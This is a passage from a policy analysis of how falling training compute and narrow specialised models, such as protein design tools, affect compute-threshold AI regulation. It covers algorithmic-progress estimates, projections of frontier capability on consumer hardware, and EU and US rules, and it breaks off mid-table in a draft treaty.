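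Evidence from the brain doesn't settle whether combining narrow models would produce a general system. Goldfeder and colleagues call the brain a system of systems, which suggests that a collection of parts can be general. Byrnes sees the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated millions of times. If Byrnes is right, a cheap general system is possible, but combining narrow models, such as a protein model and a Go program, won't produce one.

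### Specialists that speed up AI research

Narrow models could also make general systems cheaper by helping researchers improve them. Little Dragon already does this in a small way, since faster kernels let the same chips do more training in a day.

This kind of help is limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy, as Byrnes points out, and a number inside a model cannot take up less than one bit. If H100s run at 40% of their top speed, as assumed so far, perfect kernels would speed up training by a factor of 2.5 at most, far below the factor of 50 needed. Byrnes allows for larger gains, perhaps a factor of 20, when the first version of the software was written hastily, but developers can make those gains only once.

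A similar limit applies to research as a whole. If a specialist takes over a fraction f of the work and does it instantly, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

If f is 10%, research speeds up by only 11%. To make it ten times faster, AI systems would have to take over 90% of it, including choosing what to try next and interpreting odd results. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about nearly everything else here, but both expect the AI that transforms AI research to be broadly capable. Greenblatt thinks it will first appear on a large cluster, and Byrnes thinks whatever makes it good at research will make it good at other things too.

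Faster research might also mainly help large developers rather than the small groups in step 3. MIT FutureTech's *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at the 2025 frontier to improvements whose value depends on scale. Small models have gained several orders of magnitude less than earlier estimates suggested. If future discoveries follow this pattern, a company with 20,000 chips will benefit much more than a group with 16.

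It is uncertain whether general systems will be cheap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress, and finds that it could support an argument either for or against runaway acceleration of AI research. The learning algorithm that Byrnes expects would be an exception to the pattern, because researchers could test it quickly on a few chips. Narrow models that sped up such small experiments could then matter a great deal, though they would not be evidence that the algorithm exists.

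## How fast general capability is moving towards modest hardware

Researchers have measured how quickly general models are getting cheaper, so we don't have to infer the rate from Go programs. Estimates of the yearly fall in training compute range from no fall to a factor of 50. Some of that range reflects real uncertainty, but some arises because people confuse the compute needed to train a model with the cost of running it or the price of the hardware.

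### Three quantities that fall at different speeds

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as developers find better methods and better data. Hardware also gets cheaper, so the same money buys more compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one formula:

p = A(H(i))

A developer invests i dollars. H converts the dollars into arithmetic operations, and A converts the operations into the model's performance, p. Both conversions improve every year.

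The cost of running a finished model is not in the formula, and it falls at a different speed.

Hardware has improved most slowly. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy in graphics chips grew by a factor of 1.4 per year, doubling about every two years. Chips that calculate with shorter, less precise numbers increased it by up to another factor of ten, but developers can shorten the numbers only so far.

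Better methods and cheaper hardware together greatly reduce the cost of training a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 would have cost at least $4.6 million to train at 2020 cloud prices. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

### Training compute for a fixed capability

The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, a parameter or a token of training data is worth more each year. The compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 per year, or 22,000 over the whole period. The uncertainty is large, because halving times from 2 months (a yearly factor of 64) to 22 months (a yearly factor of 1.5) would fit the data.

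Developers were also using more compute every year, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a correction by Parker Whitfill that might reduce the estimated total gain from better methods by a factor of ten. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability would then have fallen by little more than half each year.

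CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that training a model to a fixed capability would become about 1,000 times cheaper in five years. That is a factor of about four per year, which matches the yearly factors of 2.8 for methods and 1.4 for hardware multiplied together.

A newer estimate uses test scores instead of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked in three steps:

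1. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.
2. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share the same training recipe but differ in training compute, F. This gave them k, the capability gained from extra compute alone, in the formula C = k log F + b.
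3. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods, which b represents. It rose by 0.297 per year, and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

The weakest part of the estimate is k, which is estimated from twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 per year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The range is 1 to 50 when statistical uncertainty is included. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They excluded distilled models, so the sixfold estimate is not meant to include what a developer can save by training on a larger model's answers.

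Reasoning models may explain part of the difference between threefold and sixfold. In the newer data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But reasoning also makes each answer more expensive, so developers are partly trading lower training costs for higher running costs.

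### Running a frontier-level model at home

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of running AI models to reach a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average.

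Using the 13-fold figure to project training compute would give the wrong answer, both because the figure includes cheaper hardware and because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. By the 6ND formula, a model with half the parameters and four times the training data takes twice as much compute to train but half as much to write each token. A developer can also distil a small model from a large one, but someone has to train the large one first.

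In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models one gaming card can run lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, and about twelve months in LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI assumed an Nvidia RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and cost under $2,500. The card can hold a model with up to 40 billion parameters if each is compressed to about half a byte.

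Epoch AI's data includes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned into s1. It came out less than seven months after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and matched it on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. An RTX 5090 can run it, although the best gaming card available when it was released could not. Training its base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take a gaming card 1,100 years.

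The real lag is probably longer than 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* supports this, although it covers open-weight models of every size. Open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

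Reasoning models also need memory for their long answers. Some average 20,000 tokens per answer, and at that length an RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters. Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, so they don't include the past year's frontier models. In a 2026 conference talk, Ahmad Osman forecast that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, roughly 18 months after the talk. According to AI Engineer's (2026) account, he considers this conservative.

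### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Large developers usually keep their training figures secret, but two of them published some in late 2026. In November OpenAI released the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, seven times as fast.

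If better methods alone had caused this, the compute needed for general systems would be falling much faster than sixfold per year. But the analysis plots loss against release dates, and OpenAI's later models may also have used far more compute. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had been unused. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks another explanation should be accepted only if it is better than this one.

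Two broader capability indices, however, stayed on trend, according to a METR note from 5 December described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how well models use long outputs. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which, as Kaplan points out, models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's data are a reason to take faster progress seriously, but they don't give a new yearly factor.

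On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning. Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by backslashN. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more than 10²⁶.

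Sam McCandlish of Anthropic added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, IT之家 reports. Ho and colleagues attribute any progress that compute can't explain to better methods, so if the leading models used less compute than outsiders assumed, methods must have improved faster than they estimated. But Anthropic is one company, it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and a small group can't use the methods it keeps to itself.

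### From a frontier run to a gaming card

These estimates allow a rough projection. Start with a general model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, which after Kaplan's disclosure is a reasonable figure for a model at or near the frontier. A gaming card performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the compute needed for the same capability has to fall by a factor of about 33,000. If it falls by a constant factor every year, then

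years = log(33,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

At threefold per year this takes about nine and a half years, and at sixfold a little under six. Sixteen H100s perform 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, which leaves only a 500-fold gap. The table also gives the times for someone who spends the same money on newer hardware, if computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Sixteen H100s | One gaming card |
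|---|---|---|
| Threefold, same hardware | 5.7 years | 9.5 years |
| Sixfold, same hardware | 3.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Threefold, newer hardware | 4.3 years | 7.2 years |
| Sixfold, newer hardware | 2.9 years | 4.9 years |

On the same hardware, a person with one gaming card could start training the equivalent of a 2026 frontier model between late 2032 and the middle of 2036, and would finish a year later. A university group with sixteen H100s could start between 2030 and 2032.

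The dates are far less certain than the table suggests. The gaming card would take seven and a half years at the fourfold rate from Llama 2, and three and a half at the twentyfold rate from Llama 3.1. At the lowest rate in the range that Ho and colleagues give, no amount of time would be enough. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research. If each year then brought two years' worth of progress at the sixfold rate, the gaming card would need only three years. Starting from a frontier model that took 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ would make less difference, saving about two years at the threefold rate and a little over one at the sixfold rate.

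The projection is harder to believe given how small the final model and its training data would be. DeepMind's 2022 research on scaling suggests training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 3 × 10²¹ operations would allow a model with 5 billion parameters to be trained on 100 billion tokens. Ordinary training would need about 80 gigabytes of memory, more than twice what an RTX 5090 has. The model would also be trained on less than a hundredth as much text as Qwen2.5, yet it would have to match a 2026 frontier model at everything from law to software. That might be possible with a very different learning algorithm, such as the one Byrnes expects, but it is harder to imagine a decade of small improvements to today's methods achieving it.

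### Gains that shrink in small runs

The projection assumes that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in every training run, large or small. Ho and colleagues also assumed this, because they didn't have enough data to test it. They mention that compute requirements might fall faster for training runs of 10²⁵ operations than for runs of 10²¹.

Gundlach and colleagues, whose earlier figures from MIT FutureTech indicated that large developers get most of the benefit from better methods, tested the assumption on small language models. They first removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the improvements together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type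 of network, while multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7.

Next, they compared LSTMs with transformers, the design that replaced them around 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew as the target got harder.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to training runs of 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. They estimate that at this size, all the algorithmic improvements since 2012 cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between parameters and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the total reduction could be only about 20-fold. A developer who stayed at that size would have gained more from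 better hardware than from better algorithms.

The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change them a lot. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that changes to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, brought a gain of perhaps tenfold. But it relies heavily on the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

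The factor of 20 does not apply to a gaming card. A card's yearly output is about 300,000 times the size of a run of 10¹⁶ operations and about a quarter of the 2023 budget. Most of the transformer's advantage is already available at that size. It is less clear whether this will hold for future methods, which companies will probably develop and test in runs of 10²⁵ operations or more.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate the problem. Sending each token through only part of a network might cut the compute needed by a factor of 4 for a run of 10²⁵ operations, but by a factor of only 1.1 for a run of 10²⁰. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, each new method applies to a smaller run than the last and reduces compute by a smaller factor.

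Suppose a year's new methods cut the computation needed by a factor of six for a run of 10²⁶ operations but only by a factor of two for a run the size of a gaming card's yearly output, with the saving shrinking steadily in between. The gaming card then needs nine years, instead of the six it would need if the saving were the same at every scale. If the factor starts at three and shrinks to one and a half, the card needs fifteen years instead of nine and a half. These figures are invented too, but they show that a moderate dependence on scale could delay the result by years without preventing it.

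Forethought calculated a more pessimistic case from an earlier version of the MIT figures. If every run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have improved by a factor of 155 between 2017 and 2025 (doubling every 13 months), compared with 21,400 for developers whose compute grew (doubling every 7 months). At the slower pace, the gaming card would need about 16 years. That pace is probably too slow, because a gaming card performs about 3,000 times 10¹⁸ operations in a year.

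Davidson thinks the correction is small, but he is addressing a different question. In his example, a company increases its training compute from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3. If it had tested the new methods at the old size, it would have measured 2.5. The two figures are close because the size of the run changed only threefold. A frontier run uses 33,000 times as much compute as a run on a gaming card, so the correction could be much larger.

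Better data could help small developers more than better algorithms do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. In one study that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the developers of a new dataset claimed that it cut the computation needed for training tenfold. Their tests included runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, which are within the range of a single gaming card. Anyone can use such a dataset once it is public. But developers increasingly use large models to write or filter their data, as ByteDance did for Seed-Coder, so the improvement may still depend on someone else's large training run.

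Finding new methods takes compute as well. An important improvement can look useless in a small experiment, so a researcher with a few chips might discard it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what happens if algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute. It measures AI capability by the length of the software tasks that agents can complete. If compute grows only as fast as OpenAI projected, agents that can reliably do a month-long task would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests. The evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute growth is limited, as the paper acknowledges. But if it does, the yearly factors in the table are partly a result of growth in compute and would shrink if that growth stopped.

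### Cheaper training also moves the frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets move further ahead.

In the projection, the access effect brings a 2026 frontier model within reach of one gaming card. Over the same years, the performance effect lets a company that still uses 10²⁶ operations train a model that would take about 3 × 10³⁰ operations with today's methods. The person with the card would therefore still be behind the frontier of the 2030s. Companies at the frontier would also be the first to encounter any new dangerous capability.

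Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone has access to the same methods, then consider what happens if they don't. Leading companies keep some of their methods secret and have been spending more on training every year. The compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Methods that work best in large training runs add to these companies' lead. These factors suggest that the access effect will be slower than the table implies and the performance effect will be stronger.

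The lead matters less for tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. A dangerous capability could have such a ceiling too. If a model is already good enough to help someone make a known pathogen, a far better model elsewhere does not make it safe. But in a direct contest, a small lead can be decisive. A company with a stronger model might find and repair software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt this would work as well in biology, where defence may be much harder than attack.

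Even with cheaper training, a small group therefore can't train a model with a dangerous capability until some time after a leading developer discovers it. For a group with sixteen H100s, the projected delay is roughly three to six years, or longer if new methods save less in small runs. If the developer releases the model's parameters, the group can use the model without training anything, as soon as it has enough memory to run it. Epoch AI estimates that a model of similar ability will fit on a gaming card within about a year.

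## Rules for specialised models, with and without compute thresholds

A limit on training runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations exempts nearly every narrow model. A government that wanted to cover narrow models could set a lower threshold for one field, as the United States did for biology in 2023.

### The biological threshold of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, made companies report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as protein or DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A company above either threshold had to describe its plans, explain how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. As Heim and Koessler point out, the order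 did not require companies to do any red-teaming. It also did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Of the nearly one hundred models that Epoch AI had collected by early 2024, only the protein language model xTrimoPGLM-100B was clearly above the biological threshold. Tsinghua University and a Chinese company developed it, so a US reporting rule would have been hard to apply. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. If their developers had kept increasing compute by 3.7 times per year, the recent rate for top protein language models, their models would have crossed it in under two years.

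The word "primarily" left a gap in the lower threshold. The language model Galactica-120B was trained with more than 10²³ operations on data that included protein databases, but most of the data was text. Epoch AI thinks the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it, while Halstead counts it as one of three models above the threshold. The same gap could have exempted a much larger model. Epoch AI calculates that a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, which could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences. If the average sequence has 200 letters, they would make up about a seventh of the data. Such a model could contain more biological knowledge than xTrimoPGLM-100B and still be below 10²⁶ operations, the only threshold that applied to it.

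The threshold was also too high to cover most design tools. RFdiffusion3, which was released when the order was no longer in force, took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train by the estimate given earlier, one twenty-fifth of the threshold.

### When a threshold for one field makes sense

Heim and Koessler propose two tests for a threshold of this kind. The first is whether scaling laws hold in the field, so that more training compute reliably means more capability and risk. The second is whether the developers able to cross the threshold are few enough for a regulator to deal with them all.

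Heim and Koessler doubt that specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold 2 pass either test. There is little research on scaling laws for these tools, and data quality matters much more for them than for general models. The tools also take about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a great many developers could cross any threshold low enough to be useful. Heim and Koessler are more open to a threshold for large biological language models, such as ESM3, but say evidence on scaling is scarce there too. They describe all of these views as initial thoughts.

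The first test can miss a capable model. STORM predicted drug binding about as accurately as Boltz-2 with a tiny fraction of the training compute, so a regulator who cared only about binding and ranked the models by compute would have looked at Boltz-2 and ignored STORM.

The second test is price. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the rental price used earlier, 10²³ operations cost about $125,000. A threshold low enough to cover RFdiffusion3 would apply to anyone with $5,000 to spend, including many university laboratories.

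Some researchers would rather decide which models to regulate by what the models can do. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) calls compute a poor proxy for risk, because a specialised model can be highly capable after little training. Rivera wants the US government to work with outside experts to define which capabilities are worrying, and then to require extra review for tools that have them. Testing directly for such capabilities can be dangerous. Halstead's alternative, reviewing published research, works only after publication, when the tool may already be free to download.

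### What a much lower threshold would catch

Small language models, like biological tools, are a reason to consider lower thresholds. Puri examined how quickly these models are improving, how much computing power a criminal would need to use them, and whether a rule could block that use without blocking legitimate work.

For the first part, Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year, apparently the year to mid-2025. Puri took this size as the 25th percentile among models that beat the score, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good small model. But 35% was a middling score, and the best model on the leaderboard had 52%. Puri also accepts that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

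Puri then simulated four campaigns, most of them based on real cases:

- **Email fraud.** A language model writes about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks. In 2015 criminals took more than $46 million from the networking company Ubiquiti by impersonating its staff.
- **Disinformation.** A language model writes 65,000 posts in two weeks, as many as a network of 13,000 automated accounts posted around the Brexit referendum.
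- **Voice cloning.** One model transcribes what the victim says, a second writes a reply and a third speaks it in a familiar voice, all within a second or two.
- **Sexual extortion.** An image model makes about 100,000 fake nude pictures over a month or more.

Puri estimated the computing involved by running small open models on a V100 and measuring the arithmetic and memory traffic needed to generate each piece of text, image or audio clip. Puri then used a simulation to scale these measurements up to the size of each campaign, varying the uncertain settings at random, and widened the resulting range by a factor of ten in both directions. Most of the range for every campaign fitted within the limits of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, and US export controls covered neither. Ten V100s were enough for even the highest estimates.

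For the disinformation campaign, a model with 7 billion parameters would perform about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations to write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. A gaming card could do this in eleven minutes at full speed, although text generation usually runs well below that speed.

The last part of the study compares the campaigns with ordinary work. The table gives Puri's estimates for five legitimate jobs, along with the figure just calculated.

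| Job | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| *Writing 65,000 disinformation posts* | *7 × 10¹⁶* |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training an advertising recommendation model once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

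Puri writes that every one of these jobs takes more computing than any of the campaigns. That can't be right for the call centre or the email screening, which take far less than the disinformation campaign. The argument still holds, because it only requires that some ordinary work takes more computing than the campaigns. A rule strict enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop a biologist from running AlphaFold on a few hundred proteins, and an advertiser from training a recommendation model.

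All four campaigns involve running models that already exist. The study is therefore most relevant to controls on who can have chips, such as export controls. A threshold on training compute would not affect someone who had already downloaded a model. Lowering that threshold to prevent new models of this kind runs into the same overlap. By the 6ND formula, training a 7-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² operations. A threshold of 5 × 10²² would cover that model, but also the volunteers who trained KataGo to play Go.

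Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these crimes, and says this is not fully proven. In one study that Puri cites, models with only 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But the evidence on fraudulent emails comes from Claude 3.5, a much larger commercial model. The assumption looks more plausible now than when Puri collected the data, because models that fit on a gaming graphics card have trailed the frontier by only about a year on public tests.

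Puri considers the objection that limits on computing at least keep harmful campaigns small. Puri agrees for mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, where more computing directly means more harm. Such limits are a weaker defence against fraud, because one convincing call can be enough.

### How current laws treat narrow models

European law deliberately excludes narrow models. The guidelines' indicative figure of 10²³ operations applies only to models that generate language or turn text into images or video, so a protein model is normally outside it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) reports that the figure was raised from 10²² in the draft. Even a large speech-transcription model, which produces text, is exempt because it can "only competently perform a narrow set of tasks", according to the guidelines as quoted by PPC Land.

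Turning a general model into a specialised one rarely creates new duties either. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning that produced s1 used about one 700,000th of the original training compute. The Commission's interpretation is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

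The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, whatever the size of the model. Halstead notes that helping to make biological weapons is not on the list of high-risk uses. To add a new area of risk, the Commission would have to ask the European Parliament and member governments to amend the law. The Commission can declare a smaller model to be a systemic risk, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this option with the high fixed thresholds in many US bills. But the model has to be general-purpose, so a chatbot with strong biological capabilities could come under the Act, while a design tool with the same capabilities would not.

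In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports. An earlier version of California's SB 53 also covered foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, below the compute threshold. Removing them was one of the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

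Federal bills have mostly followed the same pattern. As introduced in July, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they are "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with making a biological weapon, but the bill would not cover a narrow design tool that gave such help. The official in charge could raise the threshold but not lower it. That suits a law meant to cover only the few most expensive models, but as training needs less compute, more and more models with today's frontier abilities would fall below the threshold.

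One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious proposals now before Congress, all written for frontier AI. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a simpler federal bill from 2025 covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A narrow model would therefore count if it were large enough, but xTrimoPGLM-100B would have needed about 170 times as much compute as it used.

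The table applies each rule to a protein model of that size, with 6 × 10²³ training operations.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Only general models? | Covers the protein model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, biology (revoked) | 10²³ | No | Yes |
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ (indicative) | Yes | No |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
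| Federal bill of 2025 | 10²⁶ | No | No |

These exclusions are mostly deliberate. Most narrow models are harmless, and even proposals for much stricter limits, including treaties, allow them. But the revoked order was the only rule in the table that would have required developers to report a large biological model to a government.

### Restricting access to the models

Under managed access, a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets approved users send it requests. The developer can then see the requests, refuse some of them, and prevent anyone else from training the model further.

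Villalobos and Atanasov found that fewer than 3% of the more than 360 biological models in Epoch AI's collection had any safeguards, counting restricted access, refusal of dangerous requests, removal of hazardous training data and formal risk evaluations. Most biological tools pose little risk, and the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more protection, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. It does mean that restricting access would be a big change for the field. Halstead points out that biologists have strong habits of open publication, and that developers are spread across many institutions and countries and some could move if one government became strict.

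Rivera concludes that managed access is probably not appropriate for current design tools. Nobody has defined which abilities would justify it, who should run it or which users to admit. The academic groups that build most of the tools can't afford to host them, and managed access would prevent other researchers from improving on them. Rivera thinks the next few generations of tools might need it, and suggests that US national laboratories could provide the computers.

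Restricting one model also achieves little if a similar one is freely available. In a GovAI experiment, an engineer spent a weekend trying to restore a biological model's deliberately limited abilities. Righetti and colleagues saw little risk in the experiment, mainly because a similar model was freely available. Managed access is therefore most useful for a tool that is clearly better than every open one, and only until an open model matches it, which may not take long when training runs cost a few thousand dollars.

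### Controlling the training data

Controlling data is more promising than controlling compute, because narrow models often lack the data they need. Cheaper chips and better algorithms don't make measurements of dangerous viruses easier to get, so data controls would not weaken as compute thresholds do.

Rivera recommends that the government pay for large, well-organised biological datasets and put the riskiest parts, such as data on what makes viruses harmful, behind graded access controls. Biologists already know this idea, since some human health data is strictly controlled. Developers would have a reason to cooperate, since good data is scarce and a central collection would save them work. Rivera warns that broad restrictions would hurt useful research that depends on the same measurements, including work on vaccines.

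The restricted part of the data could be small. Epoch AI reports that only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, come from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease. But these sequences have been public for years, and nobody can recall the copies. Access controls can work only for new data, especially from unpublished experiments.

Developers can also leave hazardous data out of training. Rivera considers this much less effective, especially for open-weight models, because a user who has the data can add it back by fine-tuning. If the data is public, that takes little more than a weekend's work.

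### Checking orders for DNA

A design on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, and most people who need a piece of DNA order it from a company. In 2024 a group of protein designers published voluntary commitments on responsible AI, which 186 people had signed by April 2025. At a follow-up workshop, several of them argued that a design tool's output is not a hazard in itself, and that security efforts should focus on the step from design to physical product. They also pointed out that researchers have to test many designs in the laboratory to find one that works.

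Rivera agrees that this step matters but thinks the argument may soon be out of date. As tools improve, a larger share of their designs will work, so less testing will be needed. Catching a threat at the design stage is also safer than relying on one of the last checks before somebody builds it.

When Halstead was writing, US guidelines recommended that DNA companies check their orders, and the government planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that did. Privately funded researchers could still buy elsewhere, so Halstead wants the checks to be compulsory for all virus research. By September 2025 the White House was revising the guidelines.

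Checks based on known sequences can miss new designs, which is the harder problem. Rivera wants the government to fund models that predict what a protein does from its sequence alone, and to set screening standards for AI-generated designs. If the prediction models work, progress in narrow AI would improve the checks as well as increase the threat. Rivera also wants an agency to test suppliers' checks regularly and to oversee the makers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory produce DNA without ordering it.

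Compulsory screening currently has the strongest case of the three measures. It places the burden on a limited number of suppliers instead of thousands of researchers, and both biosecurity experts and many tool developers support it. Better control of new pathogen data would complement screening, since designs that get past it are likely to depend on such data.

Neither measure helps against software attacks or fraud. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program doesn't need to order any materials, and the training data is mostly public code. Puri suggests using AI for defence in these fields, for instance to recognise cloned voices. Like Pilz and colleagues, Puri doubts that this would work as well in biology, where designing a pathogen could be much easier than making and distributing a vaccine. Many organisations also lack the money or staff to defend themselves, even where AI helps defenders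 more than attackers.

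## Whether limits on large training runs can still hold back general systems

Most people who want strict limits on AI training accept step 4 of the argument. They agree that a limit works only while dangerous training needs hardware that authorities can find and count, and that the compute needed for a given ability is falling, by a factor of perhaps three to six per year. They reject step 5 if it means that limits on large training runs are futile. Some reply that a limit gains time, and that several years could matter a great deal. Others think a limit could last for decades if governments also restricted whatever lets developers train with less hardware.

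### An agreement that limits research too

The most detailed plan for a lasting limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

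The draft sets different rules for different amounts of training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
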